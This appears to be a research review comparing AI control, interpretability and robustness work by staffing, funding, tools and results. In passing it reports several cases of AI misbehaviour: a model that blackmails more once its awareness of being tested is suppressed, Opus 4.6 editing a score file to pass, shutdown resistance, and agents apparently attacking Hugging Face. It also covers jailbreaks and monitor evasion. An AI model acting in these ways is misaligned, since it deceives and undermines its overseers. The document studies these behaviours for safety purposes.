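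An obvious objection is that the company seeking approval also writes the argument for it. The company chooses the claims and tests, decides which defeaters to answer, and knows how much a delay would cost. Even honest authors who expect a system to be safe may look mainly for evidence that it is.

In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, largely because the people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. He concluded that a careful case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The manufacturer had written much of the case, and an independent adviser had failed to correct it.

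Defenders reply that the developer knows the system best and should have to justify it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the developer responsible for explaining why a system is safe enough. A written case also gives critics specific claims to attack, which they lack if the company only announces that its model is safe. Dissent reports and vetoes let employees push back to some extent, but they still work for the company.

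In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

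Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, argues that companies' present claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the conclusions. Publishing the evidence also addresses the Nimrod problem, because an adviser who overlooked a serious flaw would risk others finding it.

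Internal criticism depends on employees feeling free to disagree. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising concerns. The public accounts don't settle who is right. Even so, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to write a frank dissent report, which strengthens the argument for letting outsiders see the evidence too, whether by agreement or through legally required audits.

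## How many people and how much money does the work have, compared with interpretability?

Few people can build such safeguards or check a company's argument for them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, September 2025) estimated that technical AI safety employed about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time researchers count as one, and that policy, governance and advocacy employed about 500 more. McAleese's 2022 estimate for technical work was 300.

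### One label per organisation

McAleese lists 70 technical organisations, with a research category and an estimated number of staff for each. The totals for those still active in 2025 are as follows.

| Category | FTEs | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic (40), Goodfire (29) |
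| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute (50), METR (31) |
| Language model safety | 82 | OpenAI (15) |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 29 | David Krueger's group (15) |
| AI security | 21 | Realm Labs (6), Palisade Research (6) |
| AI control | 11 | Redwood Research (10), Luthien (1) |
| Ten smaller categories | 49 | Vincent Conitzer's group (8) |

On these figures, interpretability has eleven times as many researchers as control. The ratio is almost useless, because all of an organisation's staff are counted under one heading, whatever each person works on.

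All 40 Anthropic staff in the count are listed under interpretability. But Arb Research's December 2025 review lists thirteen safety teams at the company, and only one is called Interpretability. Another is called Control, and a third, Safeguards, works on filters like the constitutional classifiers. The interpretability category also omits DeepMind's interpretability team, which is listed under miscellaneous along with colleagues who work on loss of control. The UK institute's control researchers are counted as evaluators.

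A small change in how staff are allocated between the two fields changes the comparison a lot. Suppose that 20 of Anthropic's 40 FTEs worked on interpretability and 10 on control, and that 10 of the UK institute's 50 also worked on control. These numbers are invented, but not implausible. Interpretability would then have 102 FTEs and control 31, a ratio of about three to one.

Robustness is even harder to find in the table, because McAleese puts adversarial robustness and jailbreaks in the miscellaneous category, together with scalable oversight. Adding security (21 FTEs), chain-of-thought monitoring (4) and provably safe AI (1) to control's 11 would make 37. This wider group would need another 85 people, or 45% of the miscellaneous staff, to match interpretability. That is possible, but one can't confirm it from the table.

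### Doubts about the headcounts

McAleese told readers that he made his estimates by looking at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, and then making "an intuitive guess". Readers found errors. The table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, and the corrected version lists it once, with 30. One reader thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the table.

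Another reader noticed that McAleese's new estimates for past years were consistently higher than his old ones. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps finding people he had missed, his present figure is probably too low as well, and the true number could be 50% to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese explained that his estimates had risen because he had included more organisations this time and had assumed that each one had its present staff from the day it was founded. The first reason is close to what the reader suspected, but the second has nothing to do with missed people.

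Assuming constant staff also distorts the growth rate. Under this assumption, DeepMind had 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded, so the early field looks too large and its growth too slow. McAleese's fitted curve rises by 21% a year, but his own estimates of 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply about 26%. A reader who compared the curve with figures for AI capabilities research thought that capabilities research was growing by 30% to 40% a year.

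The data omit most groups that don't present themselves as AI safety organisations, and include only one group from China, at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The low count for China partly reflects a real shortage of money. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety work there has almost no funding, because charity law makes it difficult for private donors to support independent organisations. Technical research in China is still growing, and some companies there try to sell safety as a service.

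### Counting by topic instead

Arb Research sorted the field by research topic, which avoids having to give each organisation a single label. Its estimates are wide ranges, and the outputs it lists are mostly papers and blog posts from 2025.

| Topic | Estimated FTEs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Monitoring of chains of thought | 10–100 | 17 |
| Runtime safeguards, such as filters | 100+ | 6 |
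| **Control, monitoring and safeguards** | **115 to 250+** | **45** |
| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding (splitting activations into nameable features) | 50–100 | 44 |
| Extracting knowledge that a model does not state | 20–40 | 9 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | 11 |
| Model diffing (comparing a model before and after further training) | 10–30 | 9 |
| **Five interpretability topics** | **190–420** | **106** |

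Control alone is anywhere from a quarter to about an eightieth of the size of interpretability. If monitoring and safeguards are counted with control, the two ranges overlap. The true interpretability total is probably higher than the table's, because Arb has further interpretability entries, such as one on causal abstraction.

Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because they work on more than one topic. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, appears under reverse engineering, sparse coding and chain-of-thought monitoring. Some papers also appear twice, so at least three of the 106 interpretability outputs are repeats.

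Research on lie detectors could count as either control or interpretability. Arb puts it under interpretability, although some detectors don't read a model's internal activations. One of the outputs in Arb's lie detector row tests probes as monitors for control, and another is a progress report titled "White Box Control at UK AISI". Counting the row under control instead would give control and related areas 125 to 300 or more FTEs and leave interpretability with 180 to 370.

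The number of outputs is a poor guide to effort. At least 100 people work on safeguards and have produced only six outputs, while at most 50 work on control and have produced 22. This is probably because safeguards staff mostly work inside companies, where they produce running filters instead of papers. The 22 control outputs also vary in kind, and include software, blog posts and the Alignment Project, a government funding programme that counts as one output.

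Arb's reviewers say that they spent about two hours on each topic, used only public information, and are specialists in almost none of the topics. The range of 5 to 50 reflects how little anyone outside the companies can tell.

### Adding the universities

Both counts cover only the people and papers that the AI safety community recognises as its own. Most work on adversarial inputs happened outside that community, in university machine learning and computer vision departments. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who keeps a running list of papers on adversarial examples, put the total at more than 9,000 over ten years.

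An average of 900 papers a year is more than eight times the 106 interpretability outputs in Arb's review. This overstates the gap, because Carlini tries to list everything and Arb made a selection. Many of the 9,000 papers also describe attacks, and most concern images. Still, no plausible correction would bring robustness research down to about the size of control research.

A comparison that counts the academic literature on robustness should also count the academic literature on interpretability. Researchers in "explainable AI" have published thousands of papers on why a classifier gave a particular answer, including methods that highlight the pixels that mattered most. Safety researchers who reverse-engineer language models seldom count this work as part of their field, just as control researchers seldom count robustness work on the CIFAR-10 image dataset as part of theirs.

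The ranking therefore depends on the boundary:

| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Organisations with a safety label | Interpretability far ahead of control; robustness not visible |
| Safety research by topic | Interpretability ahead of control alone, but possibly level with control, monitoring and safeguards together |
| All academic machine learning | Robustness and explainable AI both very large, control tiny |
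| Computer security and fault tolerance as well | Control in its wide sense also very large |

Research on controlling a deliberately hostile model is the only part of the work that is small in every count that includes it. It is also the part that older fields were least likely to have covered, because they dealt with equipment such as circuit breakers and spare computers, whose failures don't depend on whether anyone is watching.

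### Staff inside the companies

The largest uncertainty is about the companies that build the models. Arb Research compared five of them and gives upper limits for the share of employees who work on safety, ranging from less than 1% to less than 5% depending on the company. It doesn't split these figures by topic.

Even so, they show how far off the totals could be. At a company with 4,000 employees, 1% is 40 people, which is McAleese's total for Anthropic. At 5%, it would be 200, and three companies with 200 each would have about as many safety staff as his whole table. McAleese counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that many others may contribute part-time.

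It is also unclear which jobs should count. Arb estimates that more than 500 FTEs, "in some sense", work on improving models' behaviour after their main training. This could count as alignment work or as ordinary product development, depending on how strictly alignment is defined. Control work is similarly hard to classify. An engineer who limits an internal coding agent's permissions is doing the kind of control work that would have saved PocketOS's database, but her job title is probably in security or infrastructure.

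Arb's percentages also leave out AI systems that do research themselves. As companies hand more of the work to agents, outsiders will learn less about how much research is happening from counting people and more from the computing power a team is allowed to use, which neither headcount covers.

### What the funders pay for

Funders seldom publish separate budgets for control, robustness and interpretability, so the best one can do is compare individual grants and programmes.

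The main philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It supports Redwood Research, the group most closely associated with AI control. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the Redwood grant at $36 million. That would be $3.6 million for each of the ten people in McAleese's table. Presumably the grant has to last for several years or pay for a much larger staff, and either way the table is a poor guide to what Redwood can afford.

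Interpretability can raise money from investors, which control research mostly can't. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 in a round that Anthropic joined. This is more than Redwood's grant, but investors expect a return, so some of it will go on products and sales. Lakera, Virtue AI and Gray Swan sell robustness, which counts as security, and McAleese lists three FTEs for each of them. The only obvious buyers of protection against a model's own hidden aims are the few companies that train the largest models.

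Government programmes fit the categories even less well. McAleese counts one FTE at ARIA in provably safe AI, but ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme mostly pays people employed elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million for outside research. Arb lists it under control, although its name and much of its agenda suggest it belongs under alignment.

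Open calls tend to cover many areas of safety research. Open Philanthropy (2025) invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety and starred its favourites, including jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment. So robustness was a high priority for the largest funder, regardless of how many people work on it. Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $5 million for work on understanding, predicting and controlling frontier systems, according to *Funding*, a directory for AI safety researchers. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's own platform for safety research on models with public weights.

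New organisations can now ask for far more money. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, announced in September 2026, offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. The same post advertises a Mathematical AI Safety Institute that hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to reach 30 to 100 by September 2027. If it succeeds, this one institute will have more staff than McAleese's whole control category, and his 2025 count will be out of date.

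### More money than people to give it away

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (March 2026), Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide made AI safety grants and together directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. Coefficient Giving expects to direct about $1 billion by itself in 2026, using money from its main partner, Good Ventures. That figure covers all AI grantmaking, not only technical research, and comes from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, in which the organisation is also trying to recruit staff.

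At $1 billion a year, each of Hazell's 30 to 60 grantmakers would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. Coefficient Giving has already closed one open call so that its staff could spend the time seeking out founders and filling gaps where no good applications had arrived. This could hurt small academic projects, which are more likely to answer an open call than to be approached by a funder, but it could help control research if the funder decides that control is one of the gaps.

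For comparison, employing all 604 people in McAleese's table would cost about $300 million a year, assuming $500,000 each, including overheads. Companies or governments already pay for many of them.

### A fortune in AI shares

Much larger sums may follow. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but Stan stresses that this projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has since listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund.

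None of this money is set aside for safety research. Global health and animal welfare charities are competing for the same donors, and many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. But even 1% of Berger's $40 billion would be $400 million a year, more than the assumed cost of the whole field in 2025.

The money also depends on the industry that the research is supposed to check. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written for a strategy meeting in October, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on the draft cited an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that donors' exposure to such a loss goes well beyond the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation, because older donors such as Jaan Tallinn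 and Dustin Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI.

According to another comment on Chen's list, a crash might do little harm because safety funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. That seems reasonable for research on systems far more capable than today's. But a crash would not shut down the agents already working in companies like PocketOS, and the groups that study how to contain them could lose their grants at the same time.

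## What have interpretability, control and robustness each delivered?

Interpretability has more researchers than control and a more ambitious goal, which is to explain what a model is doing. Yet the interpretability tool that companies have put into products, the linear probe, is one of the simplest in the field.

### Two ways to read activations

A language model represents each token of a text (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list layer by layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which gives the token a score. The simplest version then averages the scores over the text:

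score = (1/n) × Σ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, w is the list of weights and n is the number of tokens. The probe converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 and raises a flag if that number exceeds a threshold. Researchers find the weights by collecting labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and adjusting w until the probe separates them. A probe therefore outputs one number for one property, which researchers must choose in advance.

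A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It addresses a problem called superposition, which Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, describes from Anthropic's early work on language models. A model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second network that tries to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of "features". In one common version, training minimises

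loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where x is the original list and x̂ is the rebuilt one. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the price of each extra feature. Suppose three features rebuild the activations with an error of 4.0, and five features with an error of 3.5. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 5.5 and 6.0, and training favours the three. If λ is 0.1, they are 4.3 and 4.0, and it favours the five.

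For each token, the autoencoder outputs a short list of active features and their strengths. The features have no names, so people or another model label them by looking at the texts that activate them. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

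### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

A feature can have a convincing label but no practical use. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether features help detect prompts with harmful intent, a task that matters outside interpretability. They expected a detector built from a few clean features to avoid fitting accidental patterns in its training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

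The researchers used Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. They tested them on another 3,850 prompts from different sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts paired harmful-looking text with an innocent task, such as repeating the text in capitals. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

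The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they transferred less well than the probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted. A probe trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts, which shows that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

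The features did help reveal a flaw in the training data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to detect question marks, and all the questions in the data were harmless, while all the harmful prompts were instructions. Smith and colleagues corrected the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates what the autoencoder contributed. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when looking for dataset flaws.

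*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features in artificial data, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in that data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has identified the concepts a model uses.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders say that critics are testing them on the wrong job. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that they may be worse for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. The question-mark episode fits that description and is a reason to keep them for investigations. But a monitor has to look for something specified in advance, and probes have a better record at that.

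### The pragmatic turn

After cutting back its work on autoencoders, DeepMind's team announced around the beginning of December 2025 that complete reverse engineering was no longer its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they now want to validate every project on a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that stands in for a real safety problem. They think they lost time in 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity without knowing how useful any improvement was.

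Their main example came from Anthropic. In tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers identified a direction in its activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, which is called steering. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate may differ from both figures. Even so, this simple technique revealed misbehaviour that the behavioural tests had missed, and sparse autoencoders did no better at the same task.

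Some readers of the announcement objected that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. Another reader, who had doubted reverse engineering for years, thought its disappointing results were foreseeable. The team replies that part of the field should continue with basic science, but that more people already do curiosity-driven work than its results justify. The team's method can also lead away from interpretability. For example, the team traced Gemini's resistance to shutdown to unclear instructions without examining the activations.

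### Circuits and unspoken words

A list of features shows which concepts are active, but not how one leads to another. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published methods for tracing circuits, which are groups of features that activate one another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a "Dallas" feature, which activates "Texas". "Texas" and "capital" together then activate "Austin". Circuit tracing produces a diagram of such steps for a particular prompt. Amodei says the method has also shown a model planning rhymes ahead when it writes poetry.

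When he wrote in April 2025, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. The examples are good evidence that researchers can read some of a model's intermediate steps, but researchers can infer little from them about the steps nobody has traced. A diagram for one prompt also doesn't guarantee that the model will reach its next answer in the same way.

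In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a different tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer in the model. Calculate how a small change to its activations would alter the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones.
2. Average these effects over 1,000 ordinary prompts. The result is a table of numbers, J, which leaves out most of what is peculiar to any one prompt.
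3. Multiply new activations from that layer by J, and convert the result into word scores with the model's own output step.

This produces a ranked list of words that the activations dispose the model to say, now or later, even if it never says them.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a known test in which Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. The model reads that an executive is having an affair and that he plans to shut the model down the same day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed "leverage" and "survival". It also listed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the scenario as invented.

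They then removed the directions for more than two dozen such words and fragments from the activations and ran the test again. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180, or 7%. By the 3/n rule, no attempts in 180 runs rules out a rate above about 1.7%, so the rise is unlikely to be chance, though the runs covered only six prompts. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds. Removing "fictional" and "experiment" may also disrupt parts of the model's reasoning other than its recognition of tests.

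How much the lens adds depends on what the transcript already shows. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the score file instead, and the lens listed "manipulation". A log of the model's actions would have shown the edit without the lens. In another audit, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and left them out of its answer without explanation. The lens listed "fake" and "injection", which suggests that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, though nothing in its answer indicated this.

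The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that misaligned reasoning needn't pass through the part of the activations that the lens reads, especially if the behaviour is well practised. An alarming word is a reason to investigate, but finding none doesn't show that a model is harmless.

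### Predicting a model without running it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has the more ambitious aim of explaining neural networks well enough to predict their behaviour without running them, much as a physicist can often use the laws of motion to predict how billiard balls will spread over a table. At present, anyone who wants to know how often a language model will solve a certain kind of maths problem has to run it and count.

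Suppose a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. It would answer truthfully throughout training, and more tests like those in training would not reveal the problem. But a correct explanation of its truthful answers would include their dependence on that belief, so researchers could use it to predict the lies before seeing any. ARC hopes eventually to use such predictions in training to correct the model.

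This approach assumes that everything a network does has an explanation of this kind, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was. ARC's director thinks the first assumption is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds. The director puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI replaces human researchers at about 10%. The work is still at the research stage, and there is no detector that a developer could use.

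### Probes as cheap monitors

Google already uses probes in Gemini. Checking every request with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of running a chatbot, whereas a probe reuses activations the first model already computes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that these cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor.

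The simplest probe failed badly on long prompts because it averages over all the tokens. For example, if each harmful token scores +5 and each harmless token scores −1, a 200-token prompt with 100 harmful tokens averages +2, and the probe flags it. A 900,000-token prompt with the same 100 harmful tokens averages about −0.999, almost the same as a harmless prompt.

A probe can use the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average, but among 900,000 harmless tokens a few will probably score high by accident. Kramár and colleagues compromised by using the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. The last column of the table covers attacks that a language model rewrote as stories.

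| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Probe using the best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

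The 99.1% is a useful corrective to the 0.999 that Smith and colleagues reported. The two teams used different models and tasks, and combined the tokens differently, so neither result refutes the other. But even though Smith and colleagues also tested their probe on unfamiliar prompts, no one could have predicted from its near-perfect score what length alone could do.

The windowed probe solves that problem without training on long prompts, which would have made training another design about 22 times as expensive. A close variant is nearly as good as Gemini 2.5 Flash and far cheaper, with a weighted error of 2.50% compared with 2.04%. Kramár and colleagues say in their text that this variant outperformed all the language models they tried, which is inconsistent with these figures from their own table.

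The best arrangement used both, as Anthropic's newest filter does. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Flash. Together they made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error overlap.

A probe used in this way is a classifier that can meet unfamiliar or hostile inputs, so it has all the problems that robustness research studies. Better designs helped with unfamiliar inputs, but Kramár and colleagues found no significant improvement against attackers who adapt to the defence. A probe also reads the activations of one version of one model, so developers have to check it again, and perhaps retrain it, whenever they update the model.

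### The three fields compared

The same four questions give quite different answers for each field.

| | Interpretability | Control | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success? | An explanation that predicts behaviour, or a detector that beats simpler ones | A hostile model does no serious harm and still does useful work | Performance holds up under changed or hostile inputs |
| Does it withstand deliberate pressure? | The windowed probe missed 42.5% of rewritten attacks | In UK government exercises, 6% of attacks succeeded with false alarms held to 1% | The best small-image classifier keeps 73.7% accuracy; one filter withstood about 1,736 hours of attack |
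| Is it in products? | Probes are; other tools assist audits before release | Access limits and monitors are common; defences against a hostile model are mostly at the testing stage | Filters are |
| What if it fails silently? | People trust a model because of a false explanation or a clean reading | A harmful action goes ahead unless another barrier stops it | The attacker succeeds and can try again |

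The percentages in the second row can't be ranked, because each comes from a different attacker with a different goal. Robustness has the clearest scores, since people can agree on whether a picture shows a frog. Control results depend on how skilled the people playing the hostile model are, and a defence could score perfectly on safety by blocking all work, which would make it useless. Interpretability has no agreed answer for what a model is computing, so its most convincing tests use a task from elsewhere, such as catching harmful prompts or finding a planted flaw. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden fault and several others looked for it. More than one team found it, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools.

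The fields differ most in what happens when a failure goes unnoticed. A filter that misses an attack lets one harmful answer through, though the attacker can then repeat the attack. A mistaken explanation of a model's behavior mostly wastes time if it appears in a research paper, but in an audit before release it could put a dangerous model into millions of conversations.

Control research now has a real incident to study. By OpenAI's account, agents it was testing probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, on 11–13 July 2026. OpenAI discovered their role on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Both the barriers around the agents and the means of detecting a breach had failed.

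### Does safety require understanding the model?

Amodei argues that a model's outward behaviour is unreliable evidence in the cases that matter most, because a deceptive model will give whatever answers its testers want. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that attackers could exploit. In 2025 he expected interpretability to reach that point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He worried that very powerful systems might arrive first.

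Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, once held a similar view. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) he calls it an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning a standard applied to one method but not to another. Behavioural tests have deep flaws, but so do tools that leave part of the activations unexplained. He doubts that any method can make anyone highly confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable conditions. In a later correction he conceded that he had been wrong to think Amodei claimed interpretability was the only reliable route.

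He recommends a portfolio of imperfect defences. Some need no access to a model's internals. Testers can read its written reasoning, or edit that reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it is not being tested. They can also question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies. Interpretability would add a method whose errors are less likely to coincide with those of the others. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring.

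In a reply to Nanda's post, a control researcher pointed to two tasks for which interpretability is not obviously much help. One is persuading other people that a model is deceptive, since they may not accept evidence from activations alone. The other is using a model safely once its developers know it is scheming.

The Sonnet 4.5 results support part of Amodei's position and part of Nanda's. Judging the model by its behaviour alone misled the testers, and researchers discovered this by changing the model's activations, as Amodei would have hoped. But their tools were incomplete, and none could have certified the model as safe. Until a tool can, Nanda's portfolio is the better guide for a developer who has to decide about a model now.

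Its value depends on whether the methods fail on different cases. Among the attacks rewritten as stories, the windowed probe missed 42.5% and the Flash monitor missed 20.7%, but these rates alone don't determine how much the misses overlap. If the misses were independent, about 8.8% of the attacks would escape both methods. If the probe also missed everything that Flash missed, 20.7% would.

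## Why is the field called immature?

In older safety-critical industries, engineers often have to show that a dangerous failure is rarer than some fixed rate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, numerical assurances of this kind for AI systems. By this standard, a field can be mature without having solved its problem, just as structural engineers can say what load a bridge will bear without being able to promise that it will never fall.

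People give several reasons why control and robustness research is immature, some much stronger than others. The control programme is young, and capable agents arrived only recently. Companies hold the best systems and the data on how people use them. Researchers don't agree on how to measure success, and results stop holding once opponents adapt. Commercial pressure also favours work on capability.

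### Two official judgments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviewed evidence from before December 2025, found that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still fairly often. Developers cannot fully prevent their models from doing even well-known and overtly harmful things, such as giving instructions for crimes. Current techniques reduce failure rates, but not enough for many high-stakes uses.

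The experts also found little evidence about how well safeguards work outside tests, partly because companies report few incidents and differ widely in how much they disclose. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. These frameworks typically set no numerical limit on risk, and outsiders have done little to check whether the companies follow them.

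The directors of the UK AI Security Institute later warned, in a letter of 29 November 2026, that present safety techniques have significant limitations (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They saw "no reliable evidence" that these techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham asked the Institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which also promises details of new international standards.

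Safeguards may prove adequate for future models even though evidence of this is lacking. Nobody can test a safeguard directly on a model that doesn't exist yet. A structural engineer can vouch for a bridge before anyone builds it because a well-tested theory connects small trials to large structures, but control research has no equivalent. The share of harmful actions that a monitor catches from this year's agents is therefore a poor guide to the share it will catch from next year's. Image robustness research comes closer to such a theory, since Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to predict how accuracy rises with computing power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes early work on calculating how reliably weaker systems can oversee stronger ones, which may eventually allow similar predictions for control.

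### A young programme beside an older one

AI control, under that name, is only three years old and still small. Time and money may not be enough for such a field to mature, judging by robustness research. After more than a decade and over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples, the best CIFAR-10 classifier still misclassifies more than a quarter of the dataset's tiny images under the standard attack.

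*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Nicholas Carlini and others, called the gap in robustness between people and machines "astonishingly large" and noted that an attacker could often reduce a model to random guessing even where it was more accurate than people on ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-10 robustness record has risen by only 14 percentage points since that year. Funders of control research should therefore not assume that another decade of papers will bring a solution.

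Robustness research has nevertheless matured in one respect. Researchers can use shared tests to measure fairly precisely how badly the best systems handle small changes to small images. Control research is still developing such tests, which can fairly be attributed to its youth.

The field's youth explains less of the immaturity in the parts of control that come from older fields, such as limited permissions and off-switches. Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, by a scholar of technology law and ethics, argues that computer scientists have understood for decades that software with a fixed goal and no specified limits can be expected to try every available way of reaching that goal. A company that omits those limits today therefore can't attribute the omission to the field being new.

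### Agents that recently became worth studying

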